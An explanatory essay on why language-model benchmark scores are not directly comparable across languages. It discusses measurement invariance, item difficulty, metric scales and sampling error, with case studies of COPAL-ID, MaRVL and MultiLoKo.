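# Why benchmark scores are not directly comparable across languages

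## What a comparison of scores between languages assumes

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A multilingual benchmark has a version of the test in each of several languages, and developers use it to report how well a model works outside English. The result usually appears as a row of numbers, like this invented one:

| | English | German | Hindi | Swahili |
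|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 78 | 71 | 60 |

Real tables look similar. For instance, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* covers fifteen languages and gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score.

Model A may well be much worse in Swahili than in English, since it was probably trained on far less Swahili and a weaker grasp of the language would lead to more wrong answers. But the gap may have other causes too. The Swahili items may be harder (an *item* is one question, sentence or image in a test set, together with its correct answer), or the translator may have garbled some of them. The scoring rule may give lower numbers in Swahili to work of the same quality. If the test is short, part of the gap may be due to chance. The row alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the 60.

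### Parallel and localised test sets

How much the items differ between languages depends on how the test was made. A *parallel test set* has the same items in every language, normally translated from one original, most often in English. A *localised test set* has items written or collected separately for each language, so the Korean and Turkish questions may share only a subject.

For decades, psychologists taking questionnaires and intelligence tests to other countries have had to choose between translating them closely and writing new ones. He and van de Vijver (2012), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, call the first "adoption" and the second "assembly". They think assembly suits the local culture best but rules out any numerical comparison of scores across cultures. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate language models across languages, draws the same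 conclusion about local versions of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Equal scores on two versions do not show comparable performance, because nobody has matched the questions for difficulty. Some benchmark makers warn against comparing scores across languages, as OpenAI does in *Introducing IndQA*. Others add a translated set for that comparison, as in *Global PIQA* (2025).

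Translation keeps the content of test items the same, provided the translation is correct. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) re-examined MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. In one German item, a discount on "every second glass" had become a discount on each additional glass. This changed the correct answer, but the answer key still had the answer to the English question, so a model that read the German correctly was marked wrong. Such errors lower the maximum score for a model that reads the items correctly in one language, and may not affect the maximum in another. Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, note that error rates in machine-translated benchmarks differ by language, so the errors can't be assumed to cancel out.

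Translation can also make a task easier. Research on machine translation has found that a source text is easier to translate when it is itself a translation, as Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Déjà Vu*. This effect once led to false claims that machines had matched human translators.

### What harder items do to a score

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a simple formula for the way ability and difficulty combine. It is known as the Rasch model, and it gives the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

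P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty lie on one scale. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty of the item has an even chance.

Suppose that Model A has ability 1 in both English and Swahili. The English items have difficulty 0, so the probability of a correct answer is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), which is 0.73. The Swahili items have difficulty 1, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(0)), which is 0.50. The table would show 73 and 50, a gap of 23 points with no difference in ability. Item difficulty can also hide a real difference in ability. If the model's ability in Swahili were 0 and the Swahili items had difficulty −1, it would score 73 in both languages.

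The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to both leaves every predicted score unchanged. Swahili scores alone therefore cannot show whether the model was weak or the items were hard, no matter how many there are.

A direct comparison of scores between languages assumes *measurement invariance*, which means that equally able test-takers get the same expected score on every version of the test. Whether this holds depends on which groups are compared and what the scores are taken to measure. *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) gives the example of a geography test that asks for the capital of Poland. The item is fair everywhere as a test of who knows that one fact, but it is biased as a measure of geographical knowledge because pupils in central Europe have an advantage over pupils in Australia.

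Test developers usually look for biased items by comparing people from different groups who have the same total score. An item is suspect if it is harder for one of the groups. This method is hard to apply to language models tested in different languages, because it is unclear whether their total scores are comparable. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*. They took the answers of about a hundred models to MGSM and a translated MMLU, and fitted the Rasch model separately in each language. They chose as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank changed least between languages. They used these anchors to align each language's scale with the English one, then measured how much the difficulty of every other item differed from its difficulty in English.

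On average, 48 per cent of the tested arithmetic items and 32 per cent of the MMLU items showed a statistically significant shift in difficulty relative to English. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points, about the size of the gap in the worked example. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the largest systems. Shifts in opposite directions can also partly cancel in a total score. However, the method cannot detect a shift shared by all the items, including the anchors, because the alignment removes it. A parallel test set is therefore a good start, but it does not guarantee equal difficulty across languages.

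*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a dispute among survey researchers over whether strict invariance is a reasonable requirement. Welzel, who created a well-known index of "emancipative values", rejects the requirement, while Sokolov found that the index fails to meet it across countries. For benchmark scores, a looser standard is often enough, in which the departure from invariance only has to be small compared with the gap one wants to explain. Applying this standard still requires an estimate of the departure. For example, if harder items account for 3 of the 20 points between English and Swahili, Model A still has a problem in Swahili.

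### Offset and slope

Translations, summaries and image captions have no single correct answer, so benchmarks usually compare the model's output with a human-written *reference* instead of calculating a percentage of correct answers. Overlap metrics count the words or characters that the output and the reference share. BLEU and chrF do this for translation, ROUGE for summaries and CIDEr for captions. The count depends on the language as well as the quality of the output. Finnish, for example, uses word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words, so one wrong ending can stop a whole word from matching.

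A simple way to think about this is

score = offset + slope × quality

where offset and slope may both differ by language. The offset is the score that output of zero quality would still get. The slope is the number of points that one unit of quality earns. Temperature scales are the example van de Vijver and Tanzer use for an offset: Kelvin and Celsius have the same unit, but their zeros lie 273 degrees apart. Kilometres and miles, an example from He and van de Vijver, illustrate a slope, since the zero is the same and a mile is about 1.6 kilometres. Anyone can convert those, because the constants are known. For a metric in two languages they usually aren't.

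Take two models of quality 80 and 60, the same in both languages:

| | Quality | Language 1 (offset 10, slope 0.5) | Language 2 (offset 0, slope 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 24 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 18 |
| A minus B | 20 | 10 | 6 |

Model A does equally good work in both languages and scores 50 in one and 24 in the other. Expressing the second score as a percentage of the first gives 48 per cent, which is no more informative. Subtracting Model B's score from Model A's within each language does help, because the offset appears in both scores and drops out:

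(offset + slope × 80) − (offset + slope × 60) = slope × 20

The difference between two models' scores in a language still depends on the slope, which is the number of points a score rises per unit of quality. Model A leads by 10 points in one language and 6 in the other, although its lead in quality is 20 units in both.

Psychologists face the same problem when they compare people's questionnaire scores across languages. *Measurement invariance and cross-linguistic validation of the PSS-4 in university context* examines different language versions of a short stress questionnaire. The slopes matched across versions but the offsets differed, so the language groups' average stress scores were not strictly comparable.

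The straight line is a simplification, and percentages of correct answers depart from it predictably. Under the Rasch formula, a model of ability 2 scores 88% on items of difficulty 0 and 73% on items of difficulty 1, while a model of ability 1 scores 73% and 50%. The lead grows from 15 points to 23 only because the items are harder. Extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same amount only after each percentage is converted into log-odds, the logarithm of P / (1 − P), which equals ability minus difficulty under the Rasch formula.

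Scoring software can also distort the scale. A widely used program for MGSM treated the full stop as a decimal point, so it read a French answer of "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. When Peter and colleagues fixed both the number parsing and the faulty questions, most of the apparent gap between languages disappeared.

### How much is chance

A model that would get 80 per cent of all possible items right usually won't score exactly 80 per cent on a given test. The standard error of a percentage is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n the number of items. With 250 items and a rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the usual 95 per cent margin is 5 points either way. The margin is wider for the difference between two languages tested on separate items. If the scores in the table's opening row came from tests of 250 items, the margin on the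 gap between English and German would be about 7 points, so the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 20-point gap between English and Swahili would be too large to explain this way. Most of the multilingual benchmarks for generated text that Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed have fewer than 500 prompts per language.

Parallel test sets make languages easier to compare because each translated item has an English counterpart. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026), a study of social stereotypes in language models, subtracts one score from the other for each pair, which removes the large differences between items from the comparison. Kumar also measured how much average scores move when the language stays the same, by rewording the English items, mostly through machine translation into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. This movement is the "noise floor" for judging gaps between languages.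 Even with pairing, detecting small gaps requires many items. A test with about 360 items per language detected a true shift of 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in only 19 per cent of simulated trials, and Kumar estimates that reliable detection would take about 850.

Longer tests do not address the other causes. A biased item stays biased however many times researchers repeat the study, and He and van de Vijver use this to distinguish bias from random error.

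### Four uses of the same scores

If more models are added to the opening table, one per row, people will use it in four ways, and not all of them require the same assumptions.

To choose a model for Hindi, a reader can compare the models' Hindi scores. All the models answered the same items and were scored with the same metric, so a hard test or a metric that gives low scores in Hindi affects them all, and the ranking is correct as long as better answers score higher. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* has a chart for this purpose, with scores normalised within each language across the models tested. The comparison still assumes that flaws in the test do not favour one model over another, which is not always true. Kreutzer and colleagues translated prompts in five languages into another language and back, then had a third model judge the answers of two models, Aya Expanse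 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Most of the translations increased Aya's advantage. The researchers suspect that Aya's training had prepared it for translated text.

Ranking languages for one model, by reading along a row, requires far stronger assumptions. Difficulty, offset and slope must all be the same in every language, or differ by known amounts, because none of them cancels out. This condition is full measurement invariance. According to He and van de Vijver, comparing group averages is appropriate only at this level of equivalence.

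When two models have taken the same tests, the offsets cancel out of the difference between their average scores, but the slopes remain and act as unintended weights on the languages. Suppose Model B is better by 4 units of quality in a language with slope 1, and Model A is better by 6 units in a language with slope 0.5. Model A is ahead by 1 unit on average quality, but Model B is ahead by half a point on average score. Comparing models by their averages therefore requires the same languages for every model, and either equal slopes or deliberately chosen weights. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the runner-up on a European leaderboard changed depending on which group of languages was averaged.

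A developer can also compare successive releases of one model family in a single language. This is again a comparison within a column, so the offset cancels, provided that the items, prompts and scoring procedure stay fixed and the test questions are not in the newer model's training data. If another language model judges the answers, its version must also stay fixed.

Asking whether performance in Swahili is catching up with performance in English requires a stronger assumption, because it compares the gains in the two languages. Van de Vijver and Tanzer allow comparisons of before-and-after changes when the two scales have the same unit, that is, equal slopes. Percentages of correct answers do not meet that condition near the top of the scale. If the ability of the model in the Rasch example rises from 1 to 4 in both languages, with the same items, its score rises from 73% to 98% in English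 and from 50% to 95% in Swahili. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 3, although the model has improved equally in both languages.

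## Reasoning tests rebuilt for a local culture: COPAL-ID and MaRVL

When a model scores lower on a test written in Jakarta than on one written in America, the difference could come from the language, the items, or both. Indonesian makes it possible to compare items within one language, because it has two tests of everyday causal reasoning in the same format, one translated from English and one written from scratch by Indonesians.

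COPAL-ID takes its format from COPA, an English test. Each item has a premise and two alternatives, and the test-taker picks the more plausible cause or effect. If water is flowing from a tap, for example, it is more likely that someone turned the tap on than that the tap is broken. Guessing gets half the items right. For *XCOPA* (2020), Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues had one translator per language translate the 500 test items into Indonesian and ten other languages. American speakers wrote the original items, a few of which mention bowling balls, parking meters or a judge's gavel. The translators could paraphrase these or substitute something more familiar, but the situations still came from the English test. The Indonesian version is known as XCOPA-ID.

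### The same task with items from Jakarta

For *COPAL-ID*, Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues (2023) kept the format and wrote new items about life in Jakarta. In one, a child has won a place at UI, and the alternatives are that the whole family eats *nasi kuning* (yellow rice) or *nasi uduk*, another rice dish. To answer, one has to know that UI is one of Indonesia's top universities and that Indonesians often serve yellow rice at celebrations. Anyone who knows both facts will find the remaining inference about as easy as the one about the tap.

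Five people who grew up in Indonesia and knew Jakarta well wrote the COPAL-ID items, with a target of 110 each. Two of the other writers then answered each item without knowing the intended answer, and noted any problems. An item passed if both got it right and neither noted a problem. The group discussed the rest and accepted, rewrote or dropped them. They rejected an item about a signalling failure that delayed trains, for example, because nothing in it was particularly Indonesian. The finished set has 559 items, each in standard Indonesian and in the colloquial Indonesian of Jakarta. People who had not worked on the test then took it, two for each version, and averaged about 95 per cent.

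The models did worse on the new items than on the translated ones:

| | XCOPA-ID | COPAL-ID | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 5.1 |
| ChatGPT | 90.8 | 76.7 | 14.1 |
| SeaLLM-7B | 77.8 | 73.2 | 4.6 |
| Sailor-7B | 76.8 | 73.9 | 2.9 |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 76.2 | 66.9 | 9.3 |

These scores are out of date, since Wibowo and colleagues ran the two OpenAI models in September 2023 and the other three are small open models from the same period. The pattern is still useful because both columns test the same task in the same language. A general weakness in Indonesian would lower both scores, so it can't easily explain ChatGPT's 14-point drop between them.

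The differences in score understate how many more items the models didn't know. If a model knows the answer to some share of the items and guesses evenly on the rest, its score is 50 + 0.5 × share known, which is the offset and slope again, here caused by the two-choice format. On this assumption, ChatGPT knew 82 per cent of the items on XCOPA-ID and 53 per cent on COPAL-ID, a fall of 28 points. But a model won't always guess evenly. In another item, a child leaving for school either kisses the parents' hands or waits for the school bus. School buses are rare in Indonesia, so a model that relies on American habits will tend to pick the wrong answer rather than guess.

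The small gaps for SeaLLM and Sailor could be due to chance. With tests of this size, the 95 per cent margin on the difference is about 5 points for models that score around 75, and both gaps are within it. Both models were built for Southeast Asian languages, which may be why their scores fell so little. Sailor and BLOOMZ are almost level on XCOPA-ID, but Sailor leads by 7 points on COPAL-ID. If the Jakarta items were only harder in general, these two models' scores should have fallen by similar amounts. Sailor's training seems to have given it something that these items require, which may include a better command of natural Indonesian as well as knowledge of customs.

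For *LoraxBench*, Aji and Cohn (2025) removed the COPAL-ID items that depended too heavily on Jakarta and had professionals translate the remaining 365 into 19 local languages of Indonesia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91.8 in everyday Javanese and 89.6 in everyday Sundanese, but 76.2 in everyday Madurese. The customs and questions are the same in all three, so the 16-point gap between Javanese and Madurese must come from the model's command of Madurese or from the translation.

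Newer models still struggle with other questions about Indonesian customs. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (Permadi, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains two-step questions in which the model must work out which province a clue refers to, then answer a question about that province's customs. Even the best models tested had clear limitations. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, and some of the questions may be faulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated them, and when the researchers checked 3,000 by hand, 26 per cent had serious errors. Three models then filtered the full set, but in a trial, about 22 per cent of the questions they accepted were ones people had judged unacceptable.

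### Translating the local items into English

*Translate-test* checks whether a model struggles with the language by translating the test into English and running the model on the translation. If the model can reason but reads Indonesian badly, its score should rise. Ponti and colleagues found that translation-based methods did better than multilingual models on XCOPA. When Wibowo and colleagues translated COPAL-ID with the machine translation system SeamlessM4T, scores mostly fell. BLOOMZ dropped from 66.9 to 56.5 and Sailor from 73.9 to 59.6. They did not run the GPT models on the translation.

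Part of this comparison is misleading, because the examples given to the models changed along with the test. Models tested on Indonesian items had seen Indonesian examples, in training or in the prompt, while those tested on the translation had English ones. Fortunately there is also an intermediate condition, with English examples and Indonesian items:

| | Indonesian examples, Indonesian items | English examples, Indonesian items | English examples, translated items |
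|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor-7B | 73.9 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 66.9 | 65.7 | 56.5 |
| XLM-R Large | 64.2 | 53.0 | 52.1 |

XLM-R Large, an older model that needs training on the task, lost 12 points overall, 11 of them before the test was translated, so its drop provides almost no evidence about the effect of translation. For Sailor and BLOOMZ, the examples made little difference, and translating the items lowered their scores by 14 and 9 points, respectively.

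Even these cleaner falls have several possible causes. The translation system may have garbled ordinary sentences or lost an expression on which the answer depends. In one item, thieves have broken into a neighbour's house, and the alternatives are that he "can only bite his fingers" or that he "bit his finger". The Indonesian phrase *gigit jari* is a figure of speech for helplessness, but in English both alternatives sound odd. A correct translation can also remove a useful cue. A model's training data may include many Indonesian descriptions of parties that mention *nasi kuning*, but no English ones that mention "yellow rice".

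Wibowo and colleagues suspect that rare words and local terms explain the lower score on the machine-translated COPAL-ID, but machine translation mixes the possible causes together. To test the effect of local terms, people could translate the items twice, once with the terms in English and once with the Indonesian words left in place. If the score recovered only when the terms stayed, losing them would be the more likely cause. Permadi and colleagues kept local names such as *Rumoh Aceh*, a traditional house, in their English questions.

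### MaRVL and its two translations

Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) made a more informative version of this experiment for pictures. Their paper, *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, introduced MaRVL, a test in Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese. Each item is a pair of photographs with a statement, and the model decides whether the statement is true of the pair. The task copies an English test called NLVR2, whose image searches started from concepts in an English lexical database. *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (2024) notes that these concepts lean towards North American and Western culture.

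For MaRVL, native speakers chose the concepts. Liu and colleagues took 18 broad subjects, such as musical instruments, and asked five speakers of each language to name examples of each that were common in their culture. The researchers kept the most popular answers with at least two votes, which gave 86 to 96 concepts per language. About a fifth of the final concepts have no entry in the English database, including Turkish oil wrestling and the *siheyuan*, a Chinese courtyard house. Other native speakers then found about a dozen photographs of each concept.

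To make the statements, the researchers picked eight photographs of a concept at random and grouped them into four pairs. A professional linguist then wrote one statement that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. Because every statement is true half the time, a model cannot succeed on the wording alone. New annotators labelled the pairs without seeing the answers, and the original writers revised any disputed items. In a final check, people agreed with the labels 96 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 93 per cent in Swahili to 98 per cent in Tamil.

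Liu and colleagues trained two multilingual models, mUNITER and xUNITER, on the English task and ran them on MaRVL without further training. Both scored about 73 per cent in English. Their averages over the five MaRVL languages were 54 and 56 per cent, barely above guessing. A stricter measure counts a statement as correct only if the model is right about all its image pairs. Random answers to four pairs would all be right one time in 16, or about 6 per cent, and the two models averaged 5.7 and 7.3 per cent.

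Machine translation into English helped here, unlike on COPAL-ID. It raised the averages of both models to about 64, still roughly 9 points below English. To find out whether bad translation explained the remaining gap, Liu and colleagues had people translate the Chinese statements into English. Most of the seven models they tested improved by only 1 to 3 points, so the machine translation had been reasonably good. They also did the reverse, having people translate 250 of the English test's statements into Chinese. Together with the original scores, this gives every combination of items and language:

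| | Statements in English | Statements in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **xUNITER** | | |
| English test's items | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| Chinese MaRVL items | 64.4 | 55.0 |
| **mUNITER** | | |
| English test's items | 72.2 | 56.2 |
| Chinese MaRVL items | 61.3 | 56.8 |

Across the first row for each model, only the language changes, and both models' scores drop by 16 points. Down the English column, the language stays the same but the items change, and scores drop by 9 and 11 points. This is about as close as any experiment in this area comes to separating the effect of the language from the effect of the items.

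However, the two drops can't simply be added together. If xUNITER lost 16 points for language and 9 for items, it would score about 48 on the Chinese test, which is worse than guessing, but it scored 55. In Chinese, switching to the local items lowers xUNITER's score by only 2 points, and mUNITER does slightly better on them. The models were already so close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing that harder items could hardly lower their scores. Someone who had only the Chinese column would conclude that the local items made no difference. Because the share of the gap due to language depends on which change is made first, it would be wrong to give it a single figure such as 60 per cent.

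The drop in score on local items also differs between languages. UNITER, a model trained only in English, scored 73.7 on the English test. On machine translations of MaRVL it scored 70.3 for Turkish and 61.6 for Indonesian, although people did about equally well on both, at 97 and 96 per cent. All the statements had been translated into English, so the 9-point gap must come from the pictures, the statements or the quality of translation. Ranking the five languages by MaRVL score would mix these differences with the model's skill in each language.

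### Missing knowledge, weak language or hard items

A lower score on a local test set can mean that the model lacks cultural knowledge, that it handles the language badly, or that the items are harder for other reasons. Weak language is the easiest to isolate, since researchers can keep the items and change the wording. COPAL-ID does this with two Indonesian versions that have the same meaning but share so few word sequences that the BLEU score between them is only about 4 out of 100. People scored about 95 on both, and GPT-4 lost only a point on the colloquial version. BLOOMZ and Sailor each lost about 8, which suggests that they are weaker in colloquial Indonesian, since the customs tested were the same. This control works less well for idioms, because knowing what *gigit jari* means requires knowledge of both language and culture. However, idioms do not seem to have caused most of the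 errors, since the models did best on the items that Wibowo and colleagues classed as language and worst on those they classed as culture.

One way to test whether a model lacks knowledge is to supply that knowledge. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) does this with IndoCulture, a test of customs in eleven Indonesian provinces. Models answer the questions directly, then again after receiving 20 passages retrieved from a collection of cultural facts. If a relevant passage turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model probably lacked the fact, or at least failed to recall it. But a passage can also make a question too easy. Once a model has read that Indonesians celebrate with yellow rice, the item about the university tests little more than reading comprehension.

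A model's score can understate what it has learned about a culture. GPT-4 scored 89.8 on COPAL-ID with the ordinary prompt and 92.1 when told to answer from the perspective of someone accustomed to Jakartan culture. That instruction contained no facts about Indonesia, so the 13 extra correct answers suggest that GPT-4 had learned some customs but had been answering for a different setting. The human test-takers were also told to choose what was likelier in Jakarta, which makes 92.1 the fairer score to compare with their 95. GPT-4 refused to answer 15 items, and the researchers counted refusals as errors. Up to 2.7 points of its shortfall may therefore have nothing to do with knowledge or language.

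Comparing XCOPA-ID with COPAL-ID keeps the language the same but changes the items, so it cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of difficulty. COPAL-ID is hard partly because its writers were supposed to choose wrong answers that locals would reject at once and foreigners would find hard to guess, and reviewers could object if an item was too easy. Different instructions would have produced a different gap in scores. Similarly, the models tested on MaRVL had trained on NLVR2, so the NLVR2 test items resembled their training data. Their scores might also have fallen on a new set of American photographs and statements, without any change of culture.

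The content of the items also limits the conclusion. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn* that cultural image tests often reduce culture to naming objects. One Tamil item in MaRVL is about whether more than two players in yellow shirts are taming a bull. A model has to recognise the scene and count the players, so it may fail by miscounting, but it doesn't need to know what the bull-taming festival means to people.

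Human scores are only a partial guide to difficulty. Jakarta test-takers scored 95 per cent on COPAL-ID, which shows that the items are easy for people who know the city. For XCOPA, the nearest equivalent is that the Indonesian translator's own answers matched the majority of the eleven translators on all 500 test items. By these measures GPT-4 fell about 3 points short of people on both tests, so its 5-point drop between them may partly reflect noisier items. The measures are not strictly comparable, however, because the translator had judged the English originals and the Jakarta test-takers were marked against the writers' answers.

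A better control would be an American test built under COPAL-ID's rules, with items that Americans find obvious and foreigners find hard, such as one in which the Super Bowl explains a chanting crowd. XCOPA can't be that control because much of it concerns things people know everywhere, such as taps and water. Suppose a model did equally well on XCOPA in both languages, and Americans and Jakartans found their own local tests equally easy. A lower score on the Jakarta test than on the American one would then be much stronger evidence that the model had learned less about Jakarta than about America.

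## Local knowledge questions and their translations: MultiLoKo

MultiLoKo, a benchmark from Meta, contains factual questions written by the same procedure in 31 languages, including English. Unlike COPAL-ID, it therefore has an American set written under the same rules as the others. Like Global PIQA, it also pairs local questions with parallel ones.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) bases its questions on passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated how local each topic was, and the researchers dropped topics known around the world, such as YouTube. A Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden would count as very local. Native speakers then wrote questions that had one short answer and drew on several parts of a passage. The answer had to stay true over time, so a writer could ask how many medals the runner Sifan Hassan won between 2018 and 2022,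 but not how many she has won so far. Other native speakers reviewed the questions, and two more people answered each one. If either of them disagreed with the intended answer, the researchers dropped the question. Each language has 500 questions. The 250 from less visited pages form a hidden test set, and the main results come from the other 250.

### Four scores for each language

Human translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages, and each language's own questions into English. For Bengali, this gives four scores:

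| | Asked in Bengali | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions written for Bengali** | A (local score) | B |
| **Questions written for English** | C (translated score) | D |

Each is an *exact match* score, the percentage of answers identical to one on the list of accepted answers, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Hupkes and Bogoychev use the scores to calculate three other measures:

- The *mother tongue effect* is A − B. The questions stay the same and only the language changes, so a positive value means that the model did better in Bengali than in English on questions about Bengali subjects.
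- The *locality effect* is A − C. The language stays the same and the questions change, as in the comparison of COPAL-ID with XCOPA-ID. If the value is negative, a translated benchmark would have overestimated how well the model answers local questions.
- The *gap* is a model's score in its best language minus its score in its worst, using each language's own questions. If English is the best language and Bengali the worst, the gap is D − A, which changes the language and the questions together.

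The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the locality effect. Its other results fit only if the effect is the score on local questions minus the score on translated ones. With the sign reversed, Llama 3.1 405B would overtake Gemini 2.0 Flash on the translated questions, but Hupkes and Bogoychev report that no model changed rank.

Comparing C with D shows how much a model's score drops when English questions are translated into Bengali. Comparing B with D contrasts the two sets of questions in English, so the model's command of Bengali does not affect the result. However, as with COPAL-ID, a low B could mean either that the questions are hard or that the model lacks the knowledge.

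Exact match can also favour one language over another, because models phrase their answers differently across languages. In Japanese, chat models often added the polite ending *desu*, which made correct answers fail to match until Hupkes and Bogoychev removed it. Their software initially left Urdu punctuation in place, which lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out long reasoning in English and scored only 4.8 in that language, so its mother tongue effect was 24 points. The researchers recognised this as a formatting problem and left Claude out of their analysis of transfer between languages.

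### Languages change places, models do not

None of the eleven models did well. These are the results for the best three, all of which newer models have since replaced:

| | Average score | Gap | Average mother tongue effect | Average locality effect | Locality effect by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 | +6.1 | +0.4 | −21 to +15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 39.2 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −13 to +17 |
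| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 | +3.1 | +0.4 | −22 to +14 |

The average locality effect is close to zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. In one language, GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions than on the translated ones, and in another it scored 14 points higher. With 250 questions in each set and scores around 34, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest effects.

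Changing the questions also changes which languages look weak. For each model, Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked the languages by score on the local questions and again by score on the translated ones, then correlated the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations ran from 0.45 for Qwen2.5 72B to 0.88 for the chat version of Mixtral 8x22B, with GPT-4o at 0.64 and Gemini at 0.54. Chance alone probably wouldn't produce this much disagreement. Judging by how widely Gemini's scores vary between languages, sampling error would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.85.

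The eleven models ranked in the same order on both sets when their scores were averaged over all languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models on average, but not for deciding which languages need the most work.

### Easy questions or a strong language

Languages with a lot of training data, such as French, English and Spanish, generally had high scores on their own questions, while Farsi, Khmer and Malay were among the lowest. Tagalog was an exception, with the second-highest score of the 31 languages when averaged over the models, which is hard to explain by the amount of Tagalog in the training data. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked less complex questions, but they did not analyse the questions to check.

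The English translations somewhat support this suspicion. If the models were unusually good at Tagalog, it should have lost its high rank when they answered the same questions in English. Only Russian fell more than five places, so Tagalog stayed in the top seven. Tagalog may also rank high because a lot of writing about the Philippines is in English, which would make the facts easy to recall in either language.

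By contrast, three South Asian languages ranked much higher when their questions were translated and the models answered in English. Bengali and Urdu, both listed in 26th place on the original questions, rose to 4th and 12th, and Hindi rose from 14th to 5th. The models must have known many of the answers, which the local scores alone could not show, so their low scores in these languages came more from weak command of the language than from hard questions.

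Russian fell from 7th to 21st. The models may have learned facts about Russia from Russian text and failed to recall them in English. Exact match scoring could also explain part of the drop, because names are the most common type of answer in MultiLoKo and a Russian name can have several English spellings.

### What the gap measures

Hupkes and Bogoychev present the gap as a measure of parity, meaning how evenly a model performs across languages. But nobody matched the 31 sets of questions for difficulty, so a model with equal ability in every language would still have a gap. Tagalog shows how far a language can move for reasons that may have little to do with the model. The gap is especially sensitive to this problem because it uses only the highest and lowest scores, so one group of writers who asked unusually hard questions could produce the lowest score for every model.

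The way the researchers chose the pages may have made the sets more uneven. In a large Wikipedia, the 6,000 most visited pages all have many readers, but in a small one they may include much more obscure subjects. Obscurity does affect scores. The models averaged 21 on the hidden test set, whose questions come from less visited pages, and 24 on the other half.

The gap also fell, from 37 to 34 points, although the models were the same. Harder questions lower the high scores more than the low ones, which have less room to fall. For the same reason, the chat version of Qwen2.5 72B had the smallest gap, 8 points, with an average score of 2.5. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore advise reading the gap together with the average.

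Chance also widens the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across languages. If a model had a true score of 34 in all 31 languages, its highest and lowest measured scores would still typically be about 12 points apart with 250 questions per language. The leading models' gaps are much larger, so their true scores probably do differ between languages, but by how much is unclear.

Comparing the gaps of two models is safer, since both answered the same questions. GPT-4o has a gap of 49 points and Gemini has a gap of 35, with almost the same average, which is some evidence that GPT-4o performs less evenly across languages. To measure parity itself, a developer could calculate the gap on the translated English questions. That would keep the questions the same in every language, but would show only how evenly the model recalls facts about the English-speaking world.

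### Human and machine translation

MultiLoKo includes a human translation and a Google Translate version of every question. On questions translated from English, all eleven models scored lower on average with the machine translation, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. GPT-4o lost 4.5 points on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 21.6 points in one language to a gain of 6 in another. Hupkes and Bogoychev think poor translation probably made some questions unanswerable.

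Replacing human translations with machine translations hardly changed the order of the models, as with the change from local to translated questions. The two model rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and differed only by three swaps between adjacent models whose scores did not differ significantly. For the order of the languages, the correlation was 0.88. In Russian, Swedish and Urdu, the models did better on average with the machine translation, so adding a fixed correction to every machine-translated score would make the scores for some languages less accurate.

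Machine translation can also raise scores because of the text in a model's training data. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) provides the MMLU questions in 42 languages, using human translations where possible and Google Translate elsewhere. On questions that require cultural knowledge, models generally did better with the human translation in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with the machine translation in Yoruba. Singh and colleagues suggest that much of the Yoruba in these models' training data was machine-translated, so the machine-translated questions resembled it.

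However, in *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), a test of whether models follow instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in Yoruba was 7.1 per cent higher on localised instructions than on machine-translated ones. The effect of machine translation may therefore depend on the task as well as the language.

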